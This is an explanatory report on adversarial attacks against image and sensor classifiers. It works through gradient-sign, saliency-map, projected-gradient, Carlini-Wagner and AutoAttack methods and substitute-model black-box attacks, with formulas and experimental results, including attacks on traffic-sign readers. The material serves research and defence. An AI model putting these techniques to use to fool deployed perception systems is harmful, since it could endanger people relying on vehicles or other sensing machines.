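# Adversarial machine learning and the deception of AI systems that interpret sensor data

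## What does it mean to deceive a machine that interprets sensor data?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Many of these systems interpret sensor data. They turn camera images, laser scans or radar returns into statements about the world, such as that the object ahead is a stop sign, and people or other machines act on those statements. In this report, such a system is called an interpreting agent. Deceiving it means arranging the evidence so that it outputs a false statement that suits the deceiver. The attacker must intend this, but the word "deceive" does not imply that the machine has a mind.

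*Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018), a paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, sketches seven types of "intelligent thing" that might serve ground forces between 2035 and 2050. One is an "information integrator and interpreter", which would combine dissimilar kinds of information, recognise what friendly and enemy forces are doing across a whole battlefield, project what the enemy will do next and explain to soldiers the basis for its findings. It would also be "mindful of deception". Kott gives one example of what that involves, adversarial learning, and cites one work for it, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015, presented at a conference in 2016). This requirement takes up half a sentence in a paper that is mostly about a different agent, one that defends computers against malware.

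Kott's companion paper, *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (2018), lists misleading information among the enemy's weapons, along with gunfire, jamming and malware. The information a machine receives on the battlefield may contain honest mistakes, wrong conclusions drawn by other machines, or distortions planted by an enemy. In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, Kott and Stump (2019) extended this point to how machines learn. Some examples mislead by accident, as when an unsuitable action happens to succeed, while others are designed by the enemy to mislead. Kott and Stump expected protection to come from engineering that treats learning as "part of a larger system" of models and varied data, in which one part can check another.

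The three texts describe possible future systems, not fielded ones. Kott judged in 2018 that the task was far beyond the AI of the day, and the remedy that Kott and Stump propose is an untested forecast. The evidence on how deception works comes from simpler systems.

### From the road sign to the brakes

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, describes a driverless car's handling of a traffic sign as a pipeline. Light from the sign reaches the car's camera, which turns it into an image. Software prepares the image and passes its pixel values to a model. The model outputs the label "stop sign", and another part of the car applies the brakes in response.

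An adversary can step in anywhere along this path, though the demands differ a good deal from place to place:

- **In the world**, the adversary can put paint or stickers on the sign. This takes no access to the car, but the alteration has to go on working as distance, angle and light change.
- **At the sensor**, the adversary can send in a false physical signal, so that the camera or laser scanner reports something that is not there or misses something that is. The usual name is sensor spoofing.
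- **In the digital image**, the adversary can change pixel values directly. That gives exact control, and many laboratory experiments assume it, but on a real car it means getting into the electronics.
- **In the model**, the adversary can do damage before the car ever leaves the factory, by corrupting the data from which the model learns (poisoning). One variety, the backdoor, leaves the model working normally until a chosen trigger appears.
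- **At the output**, the adversary can overwrite the label on its way to the brakes.
- **At the action**, the adversary can exploit a response that is itself correct. Papernot and colleagues give the case of false images that make a car stop dead on a highway and block the traffic behind it.

Overwriting a label is more sabotage than deception. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, leaves attacks on the surrounding computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity. A sticker or a false laser pulse instead deceives the car, whose hardware and software work as built but still fail to apply the brakes.

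### Classifiers, networks and gradients

The model in the middle of the pipeline is often a classifier, a learned function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its input is a list of numbers. For example, an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 pixel intensities, each between 0 and 1. The output is usually a list of scores, one per class, each an estimate of how probable that class is. The class with the highest score becomes the label. When there are only two classes, such as "malicious" and "legitimate", a single score is enough, and a threshold separates the two.

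A neural network is one way to build such a function. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In the small example that Papernot and colleagues work through in the *Limitations* paper, a neuron receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

h = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each input counts, the bias b shifts the total, and φ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The next layer takes these results as inputs. A deep network repeats this step through many layers and can have billions of weights.

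A network learns its weights from examples with known answers. A cost function measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, and an algorithm changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the cost. The algorithm works out which way to change each weight from the gradient, which lists the rate at which the cost rises or falls as each weight changes. Papernot and colleagues trained their toy network on 1,000 examples of the logical function AND. After 100 passes through the set, its output was close to 1 only when both inputs were.

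The same calculus also gives slopes for the inputs. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 lowers the "stop sign" score by 0.002, the slope at that pixel is −0.2, and an attacker who wants to lower the score can brighten that pixel. The attacker changes the example and keeps the weights fixed, which is the reverse of training. Many attacks on classifiers are based on this reversal, including the saliency-map attack of the *Limitations* paper, which uses such slopes to choose a few pixels to alter.

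### Random noise and the worst case

The product of such an attack is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered or built so that a model misreads it. (Papernot's early papers use the term "adversarial sample".) *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines the classic case with a picture of a panda. The network labels the picture x correctly but mislabels a second picture x̃ that a person cannot tell apart from x. In symbols, ‖x − x̃‖ is very small. The difference between the pictures is the perturbation, and the bars stand for a norm, which measures its size. One norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, another is the largest single change, and some authors count the altered pixels instead.

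A useful classifier has to tolerate ordinary flaws in camera images, such as specks of dust. An adversary chooses a perturbation to make the classifier fail. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) measured how much that choice matters, using two small networks that misclassified about 1.6% of ordinary test digits. Perturbations computed against each network, with an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, made both networks get every image wrong. With random noise at a strength of 0.1, well above the crafted distortion, neither network made any errors. At 0.3, the error rates were 5% and 4.3%. Even at a strength of 1, where a person can hardly read the digits, about half the classifications were still right.

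A machine can withstand heavy random interference and still fail completely under a much smaller change that someone has chosen. Ordinary testing does not reveal this weakness, because a test set contains inputs in roughly the proportions in which they normally occur, and accuracy is an average over them. Papernot and colleagues point out in *SoK* that a model could in principle score 100% and still be wrong about many inputs that almost never occur. Those inputs rarely turn up by chance, but an adversary searches for them. Kott makes a similar distinction in describing the battlefield as a world that is hostile and "not merely randomly dangerous". The field therefore reports both clean accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly when nobody interferes, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

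An adversarial example can be noticeably altered. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call the belief that the alteration must be minimal the main misconception about these attacks. Tiny perturbations are useful for studying how unstable a network is. An attacker with something at stake will alter the input as much as the situation allows and aim for an error that the classifier makes with high confidence, since a small adjustment of the threshold would undo a low-confidence error. On a battlefield, the attacker might not hide the alteration at all. A decoy, a real object or signal made to be mistaken for something else, can fool both soldiers and classifiers.

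### What the attacker wants and knows

Whether a system can be fooled depends on who is trying to fool it. A threat model specifies what that attacker wants, knows and can do. The threat model in the *Limitations* paper covers attacks on a trained network and distinguishes four attacker goals.

The mildest goal is confidence reduction. The label stays the same but its score drops, which can be enough to silence an alarm that sounds only above a set level of confidence. In misclassification, the attacker wants any wrong label, so a stop sign may be labelled as a tree or a speed limit. In targeted misclassification, the attacker produces an input, whatever it looks like, that receives a label of the attacker's choosing. Papernot and colleagues mention Nguyen and others, who made images that look like noise but that a network labelled, with high confidence, as a television. The most exacting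 goal is source/target misclassification, where a particular input must receive a particular wrong label, such as a given stop sign being read as a specific speed limit.

The paper then ranks attackers by their access, from strongest to weakest. Its term "architecture" includes the values of all the weights.

| Level of access | What the attacker has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | The data, the network with its weights, and the training method | A complete simulation of the network and its training |
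| Architecture | The network with its weights | A simulation of the finished network, enough for the saliency-map attack |
| Training data | Similar data from the same source, but no knowledge of the network | Training a network of a common type as an approximation |
| Oracle | The ability to submit inputs and observe the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times | Adjusting each new input in the light of earlier answers |
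| Samples | Recorded inputs and outputs, with no power to choose the inputs | Probably little, unless the recordings are very numerous |

An attack that uses the model's parameters is a white-box attack, and one made without them is a black-box attack. NIST puts a range of "gray-box" cases in between. White-box access is more plausible than it may seem, because companies ship compressed models inside smartphones, and an owner with enough skill may recover the internals. An enemy could presumably do the same with a drone that comes down in its territory.

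Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker always knows what task the system performs and can therefore infer roughly what data it was trained on. Someone attacking a camera-based sign reader, for example, knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training set contained road signs.

The scheme covers only some of the attacks an interpreting agent faces. It leaves out tampering with the training data and considers only wrong classifications. NIST also includes attacks that put a system out of service or extract private information from it, and it considers attackers who can control training data, the model or source code. It counts laser scans, infrared pictures and synthetic aperture radar images as image data, so its categories apply to much more than ordinary cameras.

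### From spam filters to deep networks

Email filters were the first machines to face serious deception of this kind. In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, objected that nearly all data-mining methods assume the process generating the data does not respond to what the analyst does. The assumption fails in spam filtering, fraud detection and surveillance, because an adversary changes the data to defeat the classifier. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied one of the most common tricks, padding a spam message with words typical of legitimate mail. The filters of the time were mostly linear. They added up a weight for each word, so the padding could shift the total enough to get the message through.

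Nonlinear classifiers can be easy to evade, although for some years it seemed that more complicated classifiers might be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files against a nonlinear version. But they had not designed the attack for that kind of classifier. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, published the same year by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, and posted online in 2017, presented an attack that was designed for it. The attack followed the gradient of the classifier's score downhill and easily evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks.

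Szegedy and colleagues independently reached much the same method. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected the object or its background to look visibly different, but the changes were almost imperceptible. The group called the altered images "adversarial examples". Many readers thought the result showed a flaw peculiar to deep networks, but linear classifiers have the same problem, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out, and spammers had been exploiting it for a decade.

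## How does an attacker who knows the model compute a misleading input?

An attacker with white-box access can run the network on any input and calculate how its scores respond to each pixel. Deceiving it then becomes a numerical search. In the *Limitations* paper, Papernot and colleagues write the network as a function F and the correctly classified input as X. The attacker picks an output Y* and looks for the perturbation δ that solves

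minimise ‖δ‖ subject to F(X + δ) = Y*.

The attacker wants the smallest change δ that produces the chosen output. For images, every pixel of X + δ must also stay between 0 and 1, or the result is not a valid picture.

The smallest perturbation that makes F output Y* is hard to find because a deep network's boundaries are curved and the inputs with a given label may lie in many separate regions. A search can find one region and miss a nearer one. If F were linear, a flat boundary would separate the inputs labelled Y* from the rest, and a simple formula would give the smallest perturbation that crosses it. Exhaustive search is infeasible, since even if each pixel of an MNIST digit could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images. In practice, attackers therefore accept a small perturbation without proof that it is the smallest.

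Gradients make the search feasible because one backward pass through the network computes how the loss changes with each pixel. But the gradient is reliable only near the current image, and attacks differ considerably in how far they move before recomputing it.

Attacks also differ in what they hold fixed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attack algorithms, sorts them into two families. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, as in the formula above. A fixed-budget attack limits the size of the perturbation to ε and looks for the worst error within that limit.

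### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest fixed-budget attack comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓJ is the list of slopes of J, one per pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

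Ignoring the sizes of the slopes makes sense when the limit applies to each pixel separately. Suppose three pixels have slopes of 2, −0.5 and 0.1, and ε is 0.1. Moving only the first pixel should raise the loss by 0.2. Moving all three, each in the direction that raises the loss, should raise it by 0.1 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.26, and moving the other two doesn't reduce how far the first can move.

For logistic regression, a linear model with a single layer of weights, this step is the most damaging perturbation possible within the size limit. One such model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits altered by a step of ε = 0.25. For deeper networks the step is only an approximation, but it still works well, which the paper presented as evidence that such networks behave almost linearly. At the same ε, one deeper network misclassified 89.4% of altered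 digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a step of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. An ε of only 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to make the network label the panda picture a gibbon.

An attacker who wants a particular label t can reverse the step. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, gives the formula: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t)). This lowers the loss for t, but the attack is much weaker than the untargeted version. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner gave each image a random target label and searched for any ε that would produce it. They succeeded with 42% of MNIST digits and 2% of photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. A single long step in a direction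 computed at the original image often makes the model misclassify it, but seldom produces a chosen label.

### A few pixels at a time: the saliency-map attack

The attack of Papernot and colleagues steers the input toward a chosen class from the start. It makes large changes to only a few pixels and recalculates the slopes after every change.

In each round, the attacker first computes the network's Jacobian, which the paper calls the forward derivative. It is a table of the slopes ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, where entry (i, j) is the rate at which the score of class j rises as pixel i gets brighter. For MNIST, the table has 784 × 10 entries. The attacker applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the input, and calculates each layer's slopes from the previous layer's slopes and the weights, which a white-box attacker knows.

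The small network that learned logical AND shows how an attacker can use the table. The correct answer depends on the two inputs after rounding, so (1, 0.37) and (1, 0.43) both count as (1, 0), for which AND is 0. The network outputs 0.11 at (1, 0.37), which rounds correctly to 0, but 0.95 at (1, 0.43), which rounds incorrectly to 1. (The paper gives the change as 0.05, but the printed coordinates differ by 0.06.) Between the two points, the output rises by an average of 14 units per unit of input. Where either input is close to 0, the forward derivative is small, and a change of the same size barely affects the output. An attacker who has the derivative can therefore find in advance where a small change to the input will have a large effect.

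In a classifier with ten classes, a useful pixel has to do two things at once. The saliency score of pixel i for target class t combines them:

S(X, t)[i] = 0, if ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0;

S(X, t)[i] = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, otherwise.

A pixel's score is zero if brightening it would lower the target class's score or raise the combined score of all the other classes. Otherwise, the pixel's score is the product of the sizes of those two effects. A version of the formula with both conditions reversed finds pixels to darken.

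The second test is needed because Papernot and colleagues compute their slopes from the ten raw values that the network's last layer converts into probabilities. These raw values can all rise together, so a pixel that raises the target's value may raise the others more. With probabilities, which add up to 1, the second test would be redundant because any increase for the target would lower the total for the others. Papernot and colleagues use the raw values because the conversion produces extreme slopes that make the map less accurate.

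Very few single pixels pass both tests, so the attack picks pixels in pairs. In the paper's example, brightening pixel p₁ raises the target at a rate of 5, but it also raises the other classes at a combined rate of 0.1, so p₁ fails. Brightening pixel p₂ lowers the other classes at a rate of 6, but it also lowers the target at a rate of 0.5, so p₂ fails too. Together they raise the target at 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and lower the others at 6 − 0.1 = 5.9, so the pair passes, with a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. Larger groups would offer more choice, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and a digit image already has 306,936 pairs.

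The attack changes the best pair of pixels by a fixed amount θ, removes from the search any pixel that has reached 0 or 1, and recomputes the forward derivative for the altered image. It repeats these steps until the network outputs the target label, it reaches a preset limit Υ on the number of changed pixels, or no pixels are left to try. It never undoes a change, even one that later changes make unnecessary, so the result may not be the smallest perturbation that works.

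### The experiment on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits, which they trained to 99.41% accuracy on the MNIST test set. They took 30,000 images and tried to make the network misread each one as each of the other nine digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. They set θ to +1, so that every chosen pixel was set to full intensity, and changed at most 14.5% of the pixels in each image, or 56 pairs.

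The attack reached its target in 97.10% of attempts. The successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second. Results were almost identical for images the network had been trained on and images it had never seen. Darkening pixels succeeded in only 64.7% of attempts. The paper suggests that this is because erasing ink removes information the network could otherwise misclassify.

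Some digits were easier to disguise than others. To measure this, the paper defines the hardness of turning source class s into target class t as

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where τ is the success rate and ε (here not a budget) is the average share of pixels changed at that rate. In practice, Papernot and colleagues ran the attack under nine different caps, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. Each cap gave one success rate and one average distortion, and the area under the resulting curve is the hardness. The digits 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into something else, while 0, 2 and 8 resisted. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy, and 1 and 7 were hard. An attack that only brightens pixels can add strokes but cannot rub them out, which may be why a thin digit such as 1 is hard to reach.

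Measuring hardness takes thousands of attacks, so the paper proposes predicting it with an "adversarial distance", which is 1 minus the share of entries in the first saliency map that are above zero. An image with few pixels useful to the attacker scores close to 1. The predictions, averaged over pairs of classes, roughly matched the measured hardness. Both numbers measure resistance to this one attack only, and a better search may find a small misleading change that this one misses.

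The paper also tested whether people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could still read the altered digits. They recognised 97.4% of the unaltered images as digits and named 95.3% correctly. When the changes affected less than 14.29% of the pixels, they recognised about 95% as digits and named about 90% correctly. Above that level, only 71% of the answers were right. When each altered pixel changed by no more than 0.7, people read the digits about as well as the originals.

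Papernot and colleagues conclude that humans cannot perceive the perturbation, which is more than the study supports. Participants said whether each picture was a digit and, if so, which one, but were not asked whether it looked tampered with. In such a small image, 32 stray pixels at full intensity would be hard to miss. The study does show that people and the network classify the same picture differently, which is enough for an attack on a machine that works without human supervision.

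### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method improves greatly when the attacker takes many short steps in place of one long one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this version, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard tool. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

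xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y))).

The step size α is much smaller than ε. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed a total change of 0.3 per pixel and took 40 steps of 0.01. Because the attack recomputes the slopes at each step, it can follow the curve of the loss surface.

The two attacks are easier to compare on a network already hardened by training on adversarial examples, because either one makes an ordinary network misclassify most images. One step of 0.3 cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. Mądry and colleagues tested a hardened CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the single step, 50.0% under seven steps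 of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty.

Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum of the loss that is well below the highest one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it found were far apart but almost equally high, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher ones, so a network able to withstand PGD would withstand all such attacks, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist. The conjecture made PGD the field's usual benchmark, but later tests showed that the standard version often misses higher maxima.

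### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the minimum-norm problem. Szegedy and colleagues had made it tractable by replacing the strict demand for a certain label with a penalty, and Carlini and Wagner looked for the penalty that worked best. In the version that keeps the summed squares of the changes small, the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

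Z(x′) is the list of raw class scores, before they are converted into probabilities. Suppose the target class t scores 3 and the highest-scoring other class scores 8. Then f is 5, and it falls to 0 as the two scores become equal. If κ is 0, raising the target's score further does not reduce f. With a larger κ, the search continues until the target's score is higher by κ, so that the model makes the error with high confidence.

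The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the target class relative to keeping the change to the image small. If c is too small, the image hardly changes and the label stays correct. If it is too large, the search moves quickly to the target class but does little to limit the change. The attack finds the smallest c that works by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It keeps the pixels valid with a change of variables, setting δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) − xᵢ and searching over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the altered pixel xᵢ + δᵢ always lies between 0 and 1.

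Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f and found that the best gave perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the most common choice in earlier attacks. Its slope is about 2⁻²⁰ on average near the original image but about ½ near the adversarial example. A c large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore about a million times too large by the end.

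Carlini and Wagner also built a version that alters as few pixels as possible. Whereas the saliency-map attack adds altered pixels in pairs, this one starts by allowing every pixel to change, finds an adversarial example, freezes the pixel that contributes least, and repeats until it can no longer find one. On MNIST, with random targets, it changed 16 pixels on average, against 56 for the saliency-map attack. The 56 is higher than Papernot's 32 because the network was different and the number of changes was not capped. On ImageNet photographs, which have 268,203 colour values each, the saliency-map attack could not run because each round would have required searching about 2³⁶ pairs. The newer attack reached its random target for all 1,000 test photographs, changing 410 pixels on average.

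A third version limits the largest change to any pixel. Carlini and Wagner could use it to give an ImageNet photograph any label they liked by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change too small to see. Each of their attacks took at most a few minutes per image. They designed the three attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence from Papernot's group, and all three broke it.

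### What counts as small

The three versions correspond to the L₀, L₂ and L∞ norms. The same perturbation can be large under one norm and small under another. The table compares two perturbations of an MNIST digit. One turns 32 pixels from black to white, like an average successful saliency-map attack, and the other shifts every pixel by 0.25, like the fast gradient sign method.

| Norm | What it measures | 32 pixels from black to white | All 784 pixels shifted by 0.25 |
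|---|---|---|---|
| L₀ | Number of pixels altered | 32 | 784 |
| L₂ | Square root of the summed squared changes | 5.7 | 7 |
| L∞ | Largest change to any one pixel | 1 | 0.25 |

The first perturbation is smaller when measured by the number of pixels changed, since it changes only a few and the second changes all of them, but it is larger when measured by the biggest change to any one pixel. For comparison, Carlini and Wagner's L₂ attack needed an average distance of only 1.76 on MNIST.

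Each norm suits a different attacker. Someone who can repaint a small patch of a scene cares about how many pixels change, but hardly about how much each one changes. Papernot and colleagues expected the number of changes to matter for malware as well, because a program is harder to alter than an image. A faint pattern over the whole image has a small L∞ norm, but it requires control of every pixel.

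No norm matches human vision, as Carlini and Wagner admit. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values, but a person barely notices. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, which no classifier could classify correctly, so an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 must have come from a weak attack.

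A model that does well under one norm may do badly under another. In *AUTO-ART*, a review with accompanying test software, Talluri (2026) tested leading CIFAR-10 models against several norms and some other kinds of alteration. Their robustness in the worst case, which a real attacker would pick, was 23.5 percentage points below their average.

### The attacks that evaluators use now

Most current evaluations of image classifiers use PGD and an ensemble of attacks called AutoAttack. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), where they found two reasons ordinary PGD falls short. The first is its fixed step size, which is usually too large or too small for some part of the search. The second is the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns nearly all its probability to one label, the slope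 of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. They showed this by dividing a published defence's raw scores by a constant, which changed none of its labels but allowed PGD to succeed.

Auto-PGD, a replacement for standard PGD, starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget and halves it whenever progress slows, returning each time to the best point so far. It can also use a new loss function based on the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Dividing this difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores makes the loss unaffected by rescaling the scores. Across 43 hardened models, the best standard setting of PGD with cross-entropy reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, while Auto-PGD with the new loss reduced it to 48.53%. Both attacks rely only on gradients, so the six-point difference is evidence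 that standard PGD is not the strongest attack of this kind.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two loss functions, then a minimum-norm attack called FAB, then Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and can succeed when gradients are misleading. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 models from recent papers. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), the drop exceeded 30 percentage points for eight of the defences.

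That 2026 paper still describes PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack under the L∞ norm, and treats the fast gradient sign method as a minimum test that any robust model must pass. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) is typical of current practice. It reports accuracy under PGD, a Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, and its better small network for CIFAR-10 is 52.46% accurate under AutoAttack. The saliency-map attack is not one of these three attacks, nor is it part of AutoAttack.

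Researchers do not always run the full ensemble. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, tests a quarter of the images and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which by its own estimate makes its models look about half a point more robust. Stronger attacks keep appearing. Talluri cites one that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, and *SDM* (2026) reports state-of-the-art success rates for another. A robust accuracy figure is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a misleading input may exist even when an attack fails to find it.

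Even the choice of software can change the result. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, scoring each by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any of them found. Under the L∞ norm on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored about 97.5% and the fast gradient sign method 62.9%. But under the L₁ norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9% and the version in a popular library only about 26%. By default, the library ran the attack from five random starts instead of one, which used up the allotted computation before the attack had tried smaller perturbations.

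## How can an attacker fool a model that cannot be inspected?

Almost all the attacks described so far compute gradients from the model's weights, which a black-box attacker does not have. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes two main alternatives. The attacker can search for a misleading input by querying the target, or make an adversarial example on another model whose weights are known and rely on transferability, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another. An influential early attack combines both methods.

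### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who can submit inputs and see the label that comes back, but no scores. This attacker knows neither the target's architecture nor its training data. The plan is to train a substitute model that imitates the target's labels and then to attack the substitute, whose weights the attacker knows. It goes as follows:

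1. Collect a small starting set of suitable inputs. For a digit reader, ten images of each digit will do.
2. Choose an architecture that fits the task, such as a convolutional network (the usual kind for images).
3. Send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
5. Make one new input from each existing one, add the new inputs to the set, and go back to step 3.
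6. After several rounds, run a white-box attack on the substitute and submit the results to the target.

Step 5 decides where the attacker spends the queries. The rule is

S_{ρ+1} = {x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ} ∪ S_ρ.

S_ρ is the set of inputs after ρ rounds, and Õ(x) is the label the target gave to x. J_F is the Jacobian of the substitute F, and the square brackets indicate its row of slopes for that label. Every pixel moves by λ, which Papernot and colleagues set to 0.1, in whichever direction raises the substitute's score for the label. This is meant to give the attacker more labels where the output changes quickly. When the researchers used random noise to choose new points instead, the substitutes failed to learn, probably because those points did not resemble real inputs.

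Because each round keeps the old inputs and adds one new input for each of them, the number of queries doubles. A starting set of 100 grows to 200, 400, 800 and so on, reaching 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. That many queries may exceed a quota or alert the defender. The attacker can limit the growth with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a long list. After σ ordinary rounds, each further round extends only κ randomly chosen inputs, so the total for n starting inputs is

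n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ).

With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds cost 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries.

A second refinement reverses the sign of λ every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixels outside their valid range. In a test on images of digits, the basic substitute gave the same label as a neural-network target on 78.0% of images after nine rounds. Reversing the steps raised this to 89.3%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.9% but required only a small fraction of the queries.

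### Tests on hosted models

The company MetaMind trained and hosted neural networks for customers. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and received access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, whose design they could not see. Starting from 150 other digits, they trained a substitute model and used it to alter 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method, at ε = 0.3. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the altered images.

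The starting digits came from the same collection as the target's training data, which might have made the attack easier. The researchers therefore drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad and repeated the attack. This time the target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial images. The substitute trained from the hand-drawn digits correctly classified only 67% of ordinary test digits, compared with 81.2% for the first substitute. The attack still worked because it needs only the substitute's gradients, which correlated with the target's.

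The group also trained its own target on photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The target misread between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered signs, depending on which substitute was used to make them. The least accurate substitute, which was 60.12% accurate, fooled the target about as often as the others or more often.

Amazon and Google offered services that trained a classifier from a customer's data. After 800 queries to each, the researchers used a substitute model based on logistic regression to produce images of digits that Amazon's model misread 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was also a logistic regression, which probably explains the higher figure. In all three commercial tests, the researchers attacked models they had ordered for their own accounts. The tests were blind because the companies did not disclose the models'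 internals, but none targeted a working product.

These rates count any wrong label as a success. As ε grew, MetaMind's classifier read most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s, whatever they had been, so the attacker had little control over which wrong label it gave. Black-box attacks also need larger changes. The saliency-map attack fooled a known network by altering about 4% of a digit's pixels. When Papernot and colleagues ran it on substitutes and altered 7.14% of the pixels, the target misread only 14.7% of the resulting images on average. Altering 28.57% raised this to 55.53%. But the substitute attack gets around defences that only hide the target's gradients, because the attacker uses the substitute's gradients instead.

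### Transfer between kinds of model

The substitute for Google's model worked even though the attackers never learned what kind of model it was. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested how widely this holds, using five kinds of classifier on MNIST. The five were neural networks; logistic regression; support vector machines, which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples; decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests; and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image.

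They first trained five models of each kind, each on a separate set of 10,000 images. Logistic regression was the most vulnerable. At least 94% of the examples made to fool one such model also fooled any of the others. For neural networks, the figure was at least 49%. The other three kinds resisted better, though some examples transferred in every case.

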